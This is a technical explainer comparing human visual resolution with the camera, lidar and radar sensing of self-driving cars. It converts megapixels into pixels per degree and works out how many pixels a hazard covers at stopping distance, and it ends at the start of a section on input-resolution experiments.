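# Comparing Human Perception with Machine Vision in Self-Driving Cars

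## What drivers and cars sense with

Human drivers take in up to 90% of traffic information by eye, according to *A Framework for a Capability-driven Evaluation of Scenario Understanding* (Sohn, Reis and colleagues, 2025). Self-driving cars use cameras, and many add lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar, which measures distance and speed from reflected radio waves. People who compare eyes with car cameras often just count pixels and conclude that the eye sees better. Popular articles credit the eye with 576 megapixels, a figure that *How Many Megapixels Is the Human Eye?* (Hamer, 2019) traces to the scientist and photographer Roger Clark. Car cameras range from about 1 megapixel in older models to the 17 megapixels that Waymo (2026), which runs a driverless taxi service in American cities, announced for its newest cars.

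Comparing megapixel counts settles little. The eye's figure of 576 megapixels is calculated as if the eye were at its sharpest across its whole field of view, but it is that sharp only in a small patch at the centre. The camera's figure of 17 megapixels leaves out the lens, which may spread those pixels across half the horizon or concentrate them in a narrow cone. Neither figure measures how well the eye or camera works at night, or how a brain or computer processes the image.

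### The eye in use

The retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, has cones, which give colour and sharp daylight vision, and rods, which work in dim light. *Anatomical Distribution of Rods and Cones* (Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick, 2001) gives roughly 4.5 million cones and 91 million rods, fewer than 100 million receptors in total, and the averages in *Human photoreceptor topography* are almost the same. The optic nerve, which carries the signal to the brain, has only 0.6 to 1.2 million fibres, according to the online retina textbook Webvision. An estimate of 1 megapixel for the eye, based on those fibres, is about as defensible as 576 megapixels.

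Most of the sharpness of human vision comes from the fovea, a pit about 1.2 mm wide at the centre of the retina. It covers the central 2° of the view, about a thumb's width at arm's length. Cones are ten times sparser one millimetre from its centre. The fovea makes up 1% or less of the retina but accounts for half of the visual cortex, according to *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks* (Vater, Wolfe and Rosenholtz, 2022).

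Eyes and cameras can be compared by angular resolution, the number of pixels, or equivalent samples in the eye, that cover one degree of the view. In *Resolution limit of the eye*, Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025) measured the eye's limit by sliding a screen along a motorised rail to make a pattern finer or coarser. When their 18 observers looked straight at the pattern, the limit averaged 94 pixels per degree, well above the 60 that corresponds to 20/20 vision on an eye chart. It was 2.3 times lower with the pattern 10° to the side, and the median observer's limit at 20° was 22. Purves and his co-editors describe a steeper fall, with acuity down by 75% only 6° from the line of sight. The tasks probably explain the difference, since detecting fine stripes is easier than reading a word.

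Peripheral vision covers everything outside the fovea, and drivers use it constantly. Vater and colleagues reviewed 60 studies of driving, walking and flying and found that people use it to monitor road edges and traffic signs, and even to steer. Besides being blurry, peripheral vision makes objects that stand close together hard to identify, an effect vision scientists call crowding. A driver can notice something among parked vans without recognizing it as a cyclist.

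People compensate for the fovea's small size by moving their eyes. The eye makes about three jumps a second, called saccades, and fixates for about 200 to 300 milliseconds between them. Each jump lasts about 20 to 50 milliseconds, during which vision is largely suppressed, according to *Eye movements when viewing advertisements*. A driver therefore sees little for roughly a tenth of every second. *Types of Eye Movements and Their Functions* (Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick, 2001) reports that a jump starts about 200 milliseconds after its target appears, and that the eye can't correct its aim once it is moving. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 7 m between something appearing off to one side and the driver's fovea landing on it.

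Drivers hardly notice any of this. *Systematic Observation of an Expert Driver's Gaze Strategy*, an on-road study of a driving instructor, found that the instructor constantly scanned the whole scene and never stared at anything for long. Drivers also control how hard the task is by choosing their speed. In *Gaze Strategies in Driving*, Lappi (2022) calls driving a self-paced task because people slow down on twisty or cluttered roads, which keeps the rate at which they have to process events manageable.

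A driver's eye works like a narrow, sharp camera that swivels quickly, paired with a coarse wide-angle one. The letter chart in a clinic tests the sharp central vision of a person sitting still. The review *Visual Impairment and Driving in Older Adults* argues against relying on standard clinical tests because safe driving needs central vision, peripheral vision and other visual abilities to work together on a changing scene.

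### Cameras, lidar and radar

In a camera, a lens focuses an image onto a sensor, a chip with a grid of light-sensitive cells that each produce one pixel. The focal length of the lens and the size of the chip determine the field of view, the angle the picture covers. With the same chip, a longer focal length covers a narrower angle in finer detail. Exposure is how long the cells collect light. A longer exposure shows more detail in dark areas but blurs moving objects more. Dynamic range, the ratio between the brightest and darkest parts of a scene that the sensor can record at once, determines whether a pedestrian in the shade is visible in the same frame as a low sun.

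A camera has no fovea and its aim is fixed, so designers get detail where they want it by choosing lenses and adding cameras. Miller's late-2025 essay *Seeing Like a Sedan* reports that Tesla's recent cars carry eight exterior cameras, three of them facing forward with different focal lengths. Waymo has moved to fewer cameras with more pixels in each. Electrek reports that its newest cars have 13, down from 29 in the previous generation. Ordinary cameras don't measure distance directly, so software has to estimate it by comparing either two cameras' views or frames from different moments.

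Lidar measures distance by timing how long a laser pulse takes to reach an object and return to a detector. Half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light gives the range, so an echo that arrives after one microsecond comes from an object 150 m away. Millions of these measurements form a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture made of dots. Lidar works in the dark because it emits its own light, but rain, snow and fog can block the pulses. It also can't detect the colour of a traffic light.

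Radar does something similar with radio waves. Movement shifts the frequency of the echo, so radar can measure an object's speed in a single measurement, while a camera needs several frames. Radio waves also pass through rain, fog and plastic bumpers. Conventional car radar captures only coarse detail, so it is good at detecting that something is ahead and how fast the gap is closing, but poor at distinguishing a stopped van from a sign. Waymo says that its imaging radar builds dense maps of the distance, speed and size of objects. Its cars also carry microphones, mainly to detect sirens.

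Engineers call it sensor fusion when software combines data from several kinds of sensor into one estimate of the scene.

### The chain from sensing to action

Sensing is only the first step. Suppose a child is standing between two parked cars at dusk. The driver or car has to detect that something is there, classify it as a child and not a litter bin, and locate it 40 m ahead and half a metre from the kerb. The driver or car then has to predict what the child will do, because a child who is looking at a ball in the road calls for a different response from one who is holding an adult's hand. The last steps are to plan a response, such as braking gently now, and to act on it. Sohn and colleagues divide the same work into sensing, planning and acting, and sort what has to be understood into what, where, when and how, with anticipation linking all of them.

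Pixels matter for detecting and classifying objects and help with locating them, but they contribute much less to predicting what the child will do. A person with perfect eyesight can fail at any later step, and so can a car.

Latency is the time from light reaching the eye or sensor to the driver or car starting to act, and every step in between adds to it. A sharp image that takes a second to process can be less useful than a blurry one that takes a tenth of a second.

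In some cars the steps are hard to observe separately. According to Miller, Waymo keeps separate perception and planning networks so that engineers can find out whether a mistake came from misreading the scene or from choosing badly, while Tesla's network goes straight from camera images to driving commands. A Tesla still has to detect the child, but it's harder to establish afterwards whether it did.

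### Driver assistance and driverless operation

How good the sensing must be depends on who is watching the road. Driver assistance requires a person to supervise all the time, while in driverless operation nobody in the car is responsible for driving. On the US road safety regulator's scale of 0 to 5, the person monitors the road at levels 1 and 2, the system does so from level 3 up, and the driver's seat can be empty at levels 4 and 5. Waymo's taxis had covered nearly 200 million driverless miles by February 2026. Miller described Tesla's Supervised Full Self-Driving in late 2025 as driver assistance, despite its name.

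A driver-assistance system can miss a tyre lying in the lane and still be useful as long as the driver is looking, because it relies on the driver's fovea as well as its own sensors. A driverless car has to find the tyre itself, in every direction it might travel, and cope when one of its sensors fails or gets dirty. This is why Waymo fits cleaning systems to its cameras and relies on lidar and radar when a camera's view is poor.

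A car that drives itself until it needs help falls in between, and it needs sensors with very long range. In *Sensor Fusion* (2017), Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan calculated how fast such a car could go if its longest-range sensor reached 250 m and the driver was to get ten seconds' warning before having to take over, with room left to stop. On a dry road the maximum was 75 km/h, since the car travels 208 m in those ten seconds. With 20 seconds' warning it was 40 km/h.

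### Schoettle's 2017 comparison

The handover figures belong to a wider comparison of human drivers with the sensors of the day, and it remains a handy record of where things stood. These are its main entries:

| | Eye | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal field of view | about 120° with both eyes | 45° to 90° | up to 360° | 15° (long range) to 90° (short range) |
| Range | at least 1,000 m by day, 75 m under low beams | about 150 m, or 100 m or less for stereo | about 200 m | about 250 m |
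| Resolution | about 0.02° | varies widely | about 0.1° | 0.5° to 5° |
| Classifying objects | good | good | fair | poor |
| Estimating distance | fair | fair | good | good |
| Darkness | poor | fair | good | good |
| Bad weather | fair | poor | fair | good |

The angles in the resolution row can be read as gaps between neighbouring samples. At 100 m, 0.02° is a gap of about 3.5 cm, 0.1° is about 17 cm, and 0.5° is nearly 90 cm, which is wide enough for a pedestrian to fit between two samples.

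In the range row, 1,000 m is how far away a person can make out a pedestrian or an object on the road in daylight, while the camera's 150 m is a realistic operating range for the products of the time. In principle, the object's contrast and the size of its image on the retina or chip limit both ranges. The 75 m applies to unlit objects, so a car with its headlamps on is visible from much further away.

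Schoettle converted range into speed with the usual formula for stopping distance, *vt* + *v*²/(2*μg*), where *v* is speed, *t* is reaction time, *μ* is the friction between tyre and road, and *g* is gravity. A driver at 80 km/h on a dry road, with a reaction time of 1.6 seconds and *μ* of 0.8, travels 35.6 m before braking and 31.5 m while braking, 67 m in all. To stop within 75 m, a driver can therefore go no faster than about 85 km/h, or 60 km/h on a wet road with a slower reaction. Many people drive faster than that at night. The car with 250 m of radar range and a reaction time of half a second could stop from 210 km/h.

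The automated car's faster reactions did not always give it more time to spare than a human driver. In a case where two cars approach a crossing at 65 km/h each, the human driver could see the other car at least seven seconds before the collision, while the automated car's lidar detected it just under six seconds before. The automated car needed less time to stop, but this only made up for its shorter range, and both had about four seconds left after subtracting their stopping times.

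Nobody had published reaction times for automated cars, so Schoettle estimated them for these calculations from conversations with people who knew the systems. The calculations also assume that driver and machine both make the right decision, so they leave out much of what causes crashes. For example, Schoettle notes that some automatic braking systems wait for two sensors to agree before they act, usually to avoid braking unnecessarily, and an oddly shaped vehicle can delay that agreement.

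Schoettle concluded that machines were better at reacting quickly, performing consistently and handling many streams of information at once, while people were generally better at reasoning, perception and sensing. No single sensor matched the eye overall, so a car would need to combine data from several kinds. The comparison drew partly on a 1951 list of what people and machines each do better. In a footnote, Schoettle cited CAPTCHA puzzles, the website tests meant to keep bots out, as proof that computers were worse at interpreting ambiguous patterns, but computers have since become better at solving them.

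Newer hardware has made much of the table out of date. Waymo (2024) says its newest sensor suite has overlapping views all around the car out to 500 m, day and night, which is twice the longest range Schoettle listed for any car sensor. Its imager has 17 megapixels, compared with 5 or 8 for other car cameras. Waymo also says its cameras can pick out detail in deep shadow under direct glare better than any person can, but it gives no measurement, and a company announcement isn't enough evidence to overturn Schoettle's rating of cameras as poor in bad weather. The table also understated the eye's resolution. It listed 0.02°, or 50 samples per degree, and Ashraf and colleagues measured nearly twice that. More pixels don't settle the verdict on reasoning and perception, which depends on software.

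A comparison of human and machine vision should start by converting megapixels into angular resolution. It should then work out how much detail is needed to recognize a hazard at a distance where braking still helps, and how much of that detail remains in glare, darkness and fog. Next come attention, the prediction of what other road users will do, and learned world models, which are trained to predict how a scene will develop. The question of whether cameras are enough should come after these steps, and the whole comparison should be checked against crash records.

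## Converting megapixels into angular resolution

Angular resolution, in pixels per degree, is the number of pixels across the image divided by the number of degrees the image covers. A sensor 3,840 pixels wide gives 32 pixels per degree behind a lens with a 120° field of view, and 128 behind a 30° lens. A sensor 1,280 pixels wide behind a 50° lens gives about 26.

In the usual widescreen shape, the 3,840-pixel sensor has 8.3 megapixels and the 1,280-pixel one has 0.9. The small sensor still records nearly as many pixels per degree behind its 50° lens as the large one does behind its 120° lens. An 8.3-megapixel sensor could record 32 pixels per degree, 128, or many other values, depending on its field of view.

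Megapixel counts also overstate improvements in detail, because doubling the detail in each direction takes four times as many pixels. According to *High-Definition 5MP Stereo Vision Sensing for Robotics* (2026), five times as many pixels extend range by a factor of 2.24, the square root of five. By the same rule, the 17-megapixel imager on Waymo's newest cars has only 1.8 times as many pixels in each direction as a 5-megapixel imager of the same shape.

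A designer would instead start with the field of view and angular resolution, and calculate the pixel count from them. *Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses* (2025) describes a camera, to a first approximation, by those two quantities. Covering 120° at 94 pixels per degree, the resolution people manage at the centre of their view, would take a sensor 11,280 pixels wide.

### Checking a real camera

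Dividing the pixel count by the field of view gives the average number of pixels per degree, but with a wide lens the number in parts of the image can be far from that average. A lens without distortion projects the scene onto the flat sensor as a pinhole would, which stretches the edges of the image. *Integrated Design and Reproducible Feasibility Analysis of a Four-Wheel Rover* (2026) gives the focal length in pixels as *f* = *N* / (2 tan(*α*/2)), where *N* is the number of pixels across and *α* is the horizontal field of view. Straight ahead, one degree covers *f*/57.3 pixels.

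For 3,840 pixels over 120°, *f* is about 1,109, so the resolution is 19 pixels per degree straight ahead and 77 at the left and right edges. A pinhole-type lens this wide puts most of its pixels on the verges and the fewest on the road ahead, the reverse of what the eye does. Lens makers often deliberately distort the image to even this out. A 30° lens hardly has this problem, since its centre gets 125 pixels per degree against an average of 128.

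The table applies both calculations to the worked examples and to some real cameras.

| Camera | Pixels across | Field of view | Average pixels per degree | Straight ahead, if the lens acts as a pinhole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, wide lens | 3,840 | 120° | 32 | 19 |
| Example, narrow lens | 3,840 | 30° | 128 | 125 |
| Example, small sensor | 1,280 | 50° | 26 | 24 |
| Audi research car, four cameras | 1,920 | 60° | 32 | 29 |
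| Audi research car, two cameras | 1,920 | 100° | 19 | 14 |
| EDGAR research car, front cameras | 1,920 | 84.9° | 23 | 18 |
| Waymo's public dataset, front camera | 1,920 | 50.4° | 38 | 36 |
| General Motors test camera | 2,048 | 24.9° | 82 | 81 |

The Audi figures come from *DrivIng* (2026), a driving dataset recorded with six cameras of the same resolution. The cameras use two types of lens, and that difference alone changes the angular resolution by a factor of 1.7. NVIDIA's Hyperion 7.1 development car similarly has two front cameras with the same sensor type but fields of view of 120° and 60°.

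This calculation tends to go wrong in three ways when people work from a specification sheet. They may use the diagonal field of view, which is larger than the horizontal one and makes the camera's resolution look lower than it is. Sometimes the published images have been processed since the sensor recorded them. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which introduced the Waymo dataset, reports that its images were cropped and downsampled before release, so researchers received 38 pixels per degree but the sensor may have recorded more. Finally, the stated field of view may be nominal.

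*Evaluation Protocols and Validation for Cameras in Indoor Healthcare Monitoring* (2026) describes how to measure a camera's field of view using a sheet marked with a ruler. If the camera faces the sheet squarely from a known distance *D* and the picture captures a width *W*, the field of view is 2 arctan(*W*/(2*D*)). For example, a camera 50 cm from the sheet that captures one metre of the ruler has a 90° field of view.

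A rougher check needs only the published specifications, provided the maker gives both the horizontal and vertical fields of view. *EDGAR* (2023), which describes a research car, lists a camera with 1,920 by 1,200 pixels over 84.9° by 59.7°. The pinhole formula gives a focal length of about 1,050 pixels in both directions, so the lens behaves nearly like a pinhole, and 18 pixels per degree is the better figure for the road straight ahead.

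### Where 576 megapixels comes from

Roger Clark runs the same division backwards for the eye. He starts from a visual acuity of 1.7, where 1.0 is normal 20/20 vision, and takes this to mean that the eye can distinguish a dark stripe and a light stripe that together span about 0.6 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). Drawing the pair takes at least two pixels, so each pixel covers 0.3 arcminutes, which makes 200 pixels per degree. *Foveation Pipeline for 360° Video-Based Telemedicine* follows the same steps to set a target for a medical camera.

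Clark then picks a field of view. *if our eyes were camera how many* (2014), a blog copy of his text, works through a window 90° square first, which needs 324 megapixels, and then widens it to 120° square:

120 × 120 × 60 × 60 / (0.3 × 0.3) = 576 million

The arithmetic is fine, and Clark was open about its assumption that the eye is equally sharp everywhere. He wrote that nobody perceives that many pixels at once, and that the eye moves around the scene to collect the detail. His figure is the number of pixels a print would need so that a viewer could look anywhere in it and never find it less sharp than the real scene. Popular versions usually leave out the condition that the viewer can look anywhere, though the objection is nearly as old as the claim. When *The eye is 576 megapixels* (Batchelder, 2007) repeated the figure approvingly, a commenter questioned the same assumption.

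The 200 pixels per degree is also too high, even for the fovea. An acuity of 1.0 on an eye chart means resolving a single stroke one arcminute wide. That stroke is one stripe, but Clark's calculation treats it as a pair. Ashraf and colleagues' conversion gives 60 pixels per degree for an acuity of 1.0, and so 102 for 1.7, about half of Clark's figure. Halving the resolution in both directions cuts the total to a quarter, roughly 150 million pixels. The same factor of four appears in Digital Camera World's *Your eyes are around 124 megapixels. Time for an 8K TV?*, which gets 124 megapixels from 0.7 arcminutes per pixel over a field 130° square, and 497 after halving the angle per pixel as Clark would.

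*Sub-cone visual resolution by active, adaptive sampling in the human foveola* tested the upper limit of human acuity in 16 healthy people, who judged which way a letter E was facing while adaptive optics cancelled the blur of their own eyes. The finest detail they could resolve was between 20.6 and 28.5 arcseconds (sixtieths of an arcminute), or 126 to 175 pixels per degree at one pixel per detail. Nobody reached 200 pixels per degree, even with near-perfect optics and the very centre of the retina.

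### Measuring the eye with a sliding screen

The measurement to use for an ordinary eye comes from Ashraf and colleagues, who used a sliding screen to avoid a long-standing problem. Because a display has a fixed number of pixels, showing an in-between resolution means resampling the image, which alters the stripes being tested. Moving the display nearer or further changes the pixels per degree smoothly without altering the stripes.

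The team mounted a 27-inch 4K monitor on a 1.6-metre track in a dark room. Each trial had two brief intervals, one showing a patch of stripes as fine as the screen could display and the other a plain field, and the observer had to say which had the stripes. Software used the answers to choose the next resolution, and each threshold took 30 to 50 trials. The 18 observers had an average age of 25.5 and normal or corrected vision.

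The limit of 94 pixels per degree at the fovea is an average, and some people reached 120. Black-and-white text gave nearly the same result as the stripes. At 20° from the line of sight, the median was 22, and the preprint gives a range from about 10 to 34. People lost fine colour detail faster than black-and-white detail away from the centre. The limit for red-green stripes was 89 at the fovea, almost as high as for black and white, but it fell by a factor of 4.9 at 10°, compared with 2.3 for black and white.

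These numbers can be compared with a camera's because Ashraf and colleagues count two pixels for each pair of stripes, the minimum a camera needs to record a pair.

These figures are upper limits, though, because they were measured in much better viewing conditions than a road at dusk. The stripes had a brightness of around 100 candelas per square metre, like an office monitor, while a road under street lamps is roughly a hundred times dimmer. Their contrast was 0.96 out of a maximum of 1, while a person in a dark coat against wet asphalt may have a contrast below 0.1. Extending the preprint's fitted curve to a contrast of 0.1 lowers the limit at the fovea to about 50 pixels per degree, even at office brightness. This is an extrapolation, as the observers saw black-and-white stripes at only one contrast.

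The task was easy in other ways. Observers knew where the pattern would appear, nothing surrounded it, and they only had to notice it, whereas a driver has to find a shape among others and work out what it is. Ashraf and colleagues also point out that natural scenes rarely contain strong contrast at the finest scale, so the last few dozen pixels per degree add little outside of road signs and number plates. Among these 18 people, scores on a black-and-white letter chart had no significant correlation with the limits for black-and-white stripes, so the chart scores don't show how those limits relate to recognizing shapes.

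### Three totals for the same eye

We can recalculate the eye's total pixel count using a measured curve instead of Clark's assumption. The first step is to treat resolution as 94 pixels per degree everywhere across the 120° square, which gives 120 × 120 × 94², or about 127 million pixels.

For a single fixation the resolution has to fall away from the centre. A simple curve that fits the 2.3-fold drop at 10° is 94/(1 + 0.13*e*), where *e* is the angle from the line of sight in degrees. Cut the view into thin rings around the fixation point. A ring at angle *e* has an area of 2π*e* d*e* square degrees, and each square degree holds the square of the local resolution. Adding up the rings out to 60° gives

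∫ 2π*e* × [94/(1 + 0.13*e*)]² d*e* ≈ 4.2 million

Estimates of the human eye's pixel count are 576 million, 127 million or about 4 million, depending on the assumptions. The highest is more than a hundred times the lowest.

The total of 4 million pixels rests on some rough approximations. The curve is slightly too high further out, giving 26 pixels per degree at 20° where the median observer managed 22. With the slope of 0.16 that Ashraf and colleagues fitted to all their data, the total is 3.2 million. More than half of either total comes from beyond 20°, where they took no measurements. They tested only above and below the line of sight, but the sum assumes that resolution falls equally in every direction. Treating the view as flat overstates the total by about 5%, and a circle 120° across has about a fifth less area than Clark's square. Correcting these approximations would not raise the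 total to 40 million. Hamer gives 5 to 15 megapixels for a single glance, and the optic nerve's fibre count suggests about 1.

Which megapixel total is right for the eye depends on the claim. The large totals suit the design of a wall-sized picture that people will inspect up close. The small total is much closer to what a driver takes in during the quarter of a second before the eye jumps again. The argument "The eye has 576 megapixels, so no car camera comes near it" applies a total suited to the picture to a single glance.

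The fovea, the central 2° of the visual field, contributes only about 24,000 pixels to the total, as many as an image roughly 150 pixels square.

How the eye compares with a camera depends on direction. Where the driver is looking, the eye is about three times sharper than the wide example camera with a lens that spreads its 32 pixels per degree evenly. The two are equal somewhere between 12° and 15° away from that point, and farther out the camera resolves more detail, in every direction it covers and in every frame. The narrow 30° camera resolves more detail than the average eye even at the fixation point. For a particular hazard, the comparison depends on where the driver is looking, which drivers choose with some skill.

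### What a camera loses between the lens and the network

A camera's pixels per degree is also an upper limit on the detail in its images. It is the number of samples the sensor takes per degree, and the image may hold less detail than that by the time software uses it.

Even a perfect lens turns a point of light into a small disc, because light spreads out as it passes through an opening. The disc widens with the f-number, which is the focal length divided by the diameter of the aperture. For green light, it is about 2.3 micrometres wide at f/1.8 and 4.4 at f/3.4. With pixels 3.45 micrometres wide, the disc fits inside one pixel at f/1.8 but not at f/3.4. Real lenses blur more than this, particularly towards the edges and when slightly out of focus. A car's camera usually looks through a windscreen too, which bends the light a little further.

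Opening the aperture lets in more light and shrinks the diffraction disc, but it also narrows the range of distances in focus. Closing it does the opposite, and the camera must then amplify a weaker signal, along with its noise. Smaller pixels also hold less charge, so they have more noise and less dynamic range. Once the disc is wider than a pixel, adding more pixels increases the amount of data but adds little detail.

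Motion blur is a particular problem for long lenses. If a car turns at 20° per second during a 10-millisecond exposure, the scene shifts by 0.2°. That smears a distant object across about 6 pixels at 32 pixels per degree and about 26 at 128 pixels per degree.

Recording colour also reduces detail. Most colour sensors carry a mosaic of filters, so each cell records only red, green or blue, and software fills in the rest from neighbouring cells. In the common layout a quarter of the cells record red, so a camera with 32 pixels per degree samples red light at only 16 per degree. Video compression then discards more colour detail, because many formats store colour at half the resolution of brightness on the assumption that people don't notice. Ashraf and colleagues found that this assumption holds for yellow and violet but not for red and green, which traffic lights use.

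Bar-Shalom, Philipp and Kishon (2025), in *On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection*, tested how a camera's aperture affects the detection of traffic lights and signs. They compared four apertures for a General Motors camera: a circle at f/1.8, a plus shape at f/2.4, and horizontal and vertical slits at f/3.4 that let in 28% as much light as the circle. They blurred about 41,000 computer-generated road images as each aperture would, added four levels of noise, and trained a small object-detection network on every combination.

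The aperture made no statistically significant difference, including in all 48 comparisons for the smallest objects, up to 32 pixels on a side. The plus shape gave a sharper image than the circle in optical simulation, but the network did no better with it. Noise had little effect until the highest level, which clearly hurt detection at every size the team reported. They concluded that a carmaker might be able to use smaller, cheaper lenses.

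The result is useful but narrow. The images were synthetic, and the targets were signs and lights, which are designed to be easy to see, with no pedestrians or debris. Only about 1% of the examples were under 23 pixels on a side, although blur should matter most for these distant objects. With five training runs per condition, a modest difference could easily go undetected. Each network was also trained on images with the same blur and noise as its test images, so the effect might have been larger for a network trained on clean images.

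The biggest loss of resolution often comes last, when engineers shrink the image before it reaches the network because more pixels take longer to process. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) used a car with five cameras of 1,920 by 1,200 pixels and a rear one of 2,592 by 2,048, then resized and cropped every image to 704 by 256. That keeps 8% of the pixels in each image from the five. *Language2Drive* (2026), which tests driving models in simulation, typically uses images 896 pixels wide over a 100° view, or 9 pixels per degree. On the fitted curve, a person's vision is that coarse nearly 60° from the line of sight.

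Cropping discards part of the view and keeps the detail in the rest, while resizing keeps the whole view but reduces detail everywhere. *Integrated Design and Reproducible Feasibility Analysis of a Four-Wheel Rover* gives the example of a camera 4,608 pixels wide with a 66° view. A feature 30 cm across and 15 m away covers 71 pixels in the full image and 30 after the image is resized to 1,920 pixels wide. The figures to ask a carmaker for are therefore the width of the image at the network's input and the angle that image covers.

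Some networks seem to need little image detail. The network in *VLG-Drive* (2026) plans a path from three front cameras and reduces each image to a grid of 17 by 30 cells, each summarising a block of 64 by 64 pixels. A cell can hold far more than an average colour, so this is less drastic than shrinking the image to 30 pixels across. In an earlier version with only the front camera, an even coarser grid of 8 by 11 lowered the planning score only from 87.37 to 86.74. Driving may need much less detail than the push for more megapixels implies. Alternatively, the recorded drives may include few moments that depend on seeing something small and far away, so losing that detail would barely change the average score.

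## Working out how much detail a hazard needs

Calculating how many pixels a car needs for one hazard at one speed is more informative than an average score, which can hide rare hazards. The calculation takes five steps.

1. Choose a speed.
2. Calculate how far the car travels before it can stop.
3. Calculate the angle the hazard covers at that distance.
4. Multiply the angle by the camera's pixels per degree. The result is the pixels on target, the number of pixels the object covers in the image, usually counted along its height.
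5. Compare that number with what a detector needs for that kind of object.

### From speed to stopping distance

Schoettle's formula for stopping distance, with the deceleration written as *a*, is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

where *v* is the speed and *t* is the latency. The first term is the distance the car covers before the brakes act, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), with hard braking of 7 m/s², a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs 45 + 64 = 109 m. A machine that takes half a second needs 15 + 64 = 79 m. On a wet road with half the grip, the driver needs 174 m.

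The required detection range depends heavily on *t* and *a*, but people who quote a range often leave them out. Jobert, Delubac and colleagues (2024), in *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking*, calculated that a car at 60 km/h must detect a pedestrian at 46 m. They assumed a one-second reaction and braking at half the acceleration of gravity. Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *Descriptor*, gave almost the same distance, 50 m, for a car at 100 km/h. They assumed an almost instant reaction, and their figure implies braking at 7.7 m/s². Under Jobert and colleagues' assumptions, the car at 100 km/h would need 106 m. The two papers use very different assumptions even though they share two authors.

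### From distance to pixels

An object of height *h* at distance *d* covers about 57.3*h*/*d* degrees. A pedestrian 1.7 m tall at 109 m covers 0.89°, or about 29 pixels for a camera with 32 pixels per degree. At the same distance, debris 15 cm high covers 0.08°, which is 2.5 pixels for that camera and about 10 for one with 128 pixels per degree.

| Hazard at 109 m | Wide camera, pinhole lens (19 per degree) | Wide camera, even spread (32) | Eye, looking straight at it (94) | Narrow camera (128) |
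|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 1.7 m | 17 | 29 | 84 | 114 |
| Child, 1 m | 10 | 17 | 49 | 67 |
| Debris, 15 cm | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7 | 10 |

Detectors typically need about 20 pixels for a pedestrian. The adult is already large enough at 32 pixels per degree, so quadrupling the resolution changes little. The same increase enlarges the debris from a speck to something a detector might find. The child falls between these cases, at just under 20 pixels on the wide camera.

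The comparison with the eye assumes the best case for the driver, because the eye reaches 94 samples per degree only for strong contrast at the point of fixation. If the debris were 20° to the side, the driver would have fewer than two samples on it.

Resizing an image can remove detail before the network uses it. Some driving models receive 9 pixels per degree after resizing, so the adult covers only 8 pixels. Lower latency also helps, because a car that needs only 79 m to stop can detect the object later, when it looks larger. At 79 m, the debris covers 3.5 pixels on the wide camera and 14 on the narrow one.

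The same calculation can start with a camera's resolution and give the maximum speed from which the car can stop in time. If a detector needs 10 pixels on the 15 cm object, a camera with 32 pixels per degree provides them up to 27 m away, and a car with half a second of latency can stop within that distance from speeds up to 59 km/h. With 128 pixels per degree, the distance rises to 110 m and the speed to 129 km/h. Claims that a car can see well enough for motorway driving should include a calculation like this one and state the size of the smallest object the car has to stop for.

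For lidar, the equivalent of counting rows of pixels on a target is counting the laser beams that hit it. Ding, Song and colleagues (2026), in *RESOLVE*, mounted lidars with 16, 64 and 128 beams at a road junction. The 128-beam model spreads its beams over 45° vertically, which is only 2.8 per degree. At 79 m, three or four beams would hit an adult, and the 15 cm object would usually fall between two. One of the detectors they tested scored 85.7 with 16 beams, 94.9 with 64 and 95.4 with 128, so going from 64 to 128 added very little. However, all the tests were at fairly short range, within about 90 m.

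### The 20-pixel rule

According to Jobert and colleagues, a pedestrian must be about 20 pixels tall in a thermal camera's image for a typical neural network to detect them with high confidence. Thermal cameras record the heat that bodies give off. The researchers call the rule empirical and conservative. They tested it with two thermal cameras, one with 320 by 240 pixels and one with 640 by 480, by filming a man, a woman, a cyclist and a man with a German shepherd at various distances, in town and country, by day, at dusk and at night.

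The network's confidence fell to 80% at 90 m with the smaller camera and at 140 m with the larger one. People covered about 10 and 15 pixels at those distances, so 20 pixels leaves some margin. The 80% threshold is also a choice, and a stricter one would cause fewer false alarms but shorten the range.

The thresholds for visible-light cameras mostly come from the datasets researchers use to score detectors. *The Adaptability and Challenges of Autonomous Vehicles to Pedestrians in Urban China* (2020) collects several. KITTI, a driving dataset, has a minimum object height of 25 pixels at its moderate and hard levels. COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, counts anything under 32 by 32 pixels as small. In 2009 Dollár and colleagues argued that pedestrians between 30 and 80 pixels tall matter most for driving, which they equated with distances of 60 m to 20 m.

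These numbers are conventions about what to score, and the corresponding distances depend on the camera. If a person 60 m away covers 30 pixels, the camera has about 18 pixels per degree. With 32 pixels per degree, the same person would cover 30 pixels at 104 m.

How many pixels a detector really needs also depends on the scene and on its training:

- **Contrast.** A warm body against a cold road stands out in a thermal image, so 20 pixels go a long way. A person in a dark coat on wet asphalt may need many more in a visible-light image, or may not show up at all.
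- **Clutter.** Jobert and colleagues show a scene in which a network using visible-light images detected pictures of people on displays as pedestrians. More pixels wouldn't have prevented that mistake.
- **The object itself.** In simulated images, *Improve bounding box in Carla Simulator* (2025) found high accuracy for traffic lights despite their small size, probably because they look so distinctive.
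- **Training data.** Jobert and colleagues trained on only 5,700 pairs of images and warn that their results depend on the data, the image processing and the network. A network that has seen few small people will need larger ones. More than 35% of the people annotated in the dataset of Arbez and colleagues are 29 pixels tall or less, partly to address this.

Road debris has no comparable rule, although *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025) cites AAA Foundation figures for 2011 to 2014 that link it to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year. Some obstacle detection tests leave out the objects that are hard to see. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) removed obstacles smaller than 100 pixels in area from one dataset and smaller than 225 pixels from two others, while noting that very small obstacles were frequent in all three. If the 15 cm object is as wide as it is high, it covers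 about 6 pixels at 109 m on the wide camera and about 100 on the narrow one, so a detector could miss it every time on the wide camera without lowering its score.

### Experiments on input resolution

Researchers usually test the value of detail by training the same network on larger and smaller versions of the same images. They mostly report mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 (or 0 to 100%) that rises when the network finds more objects and falls when it makes false detections.

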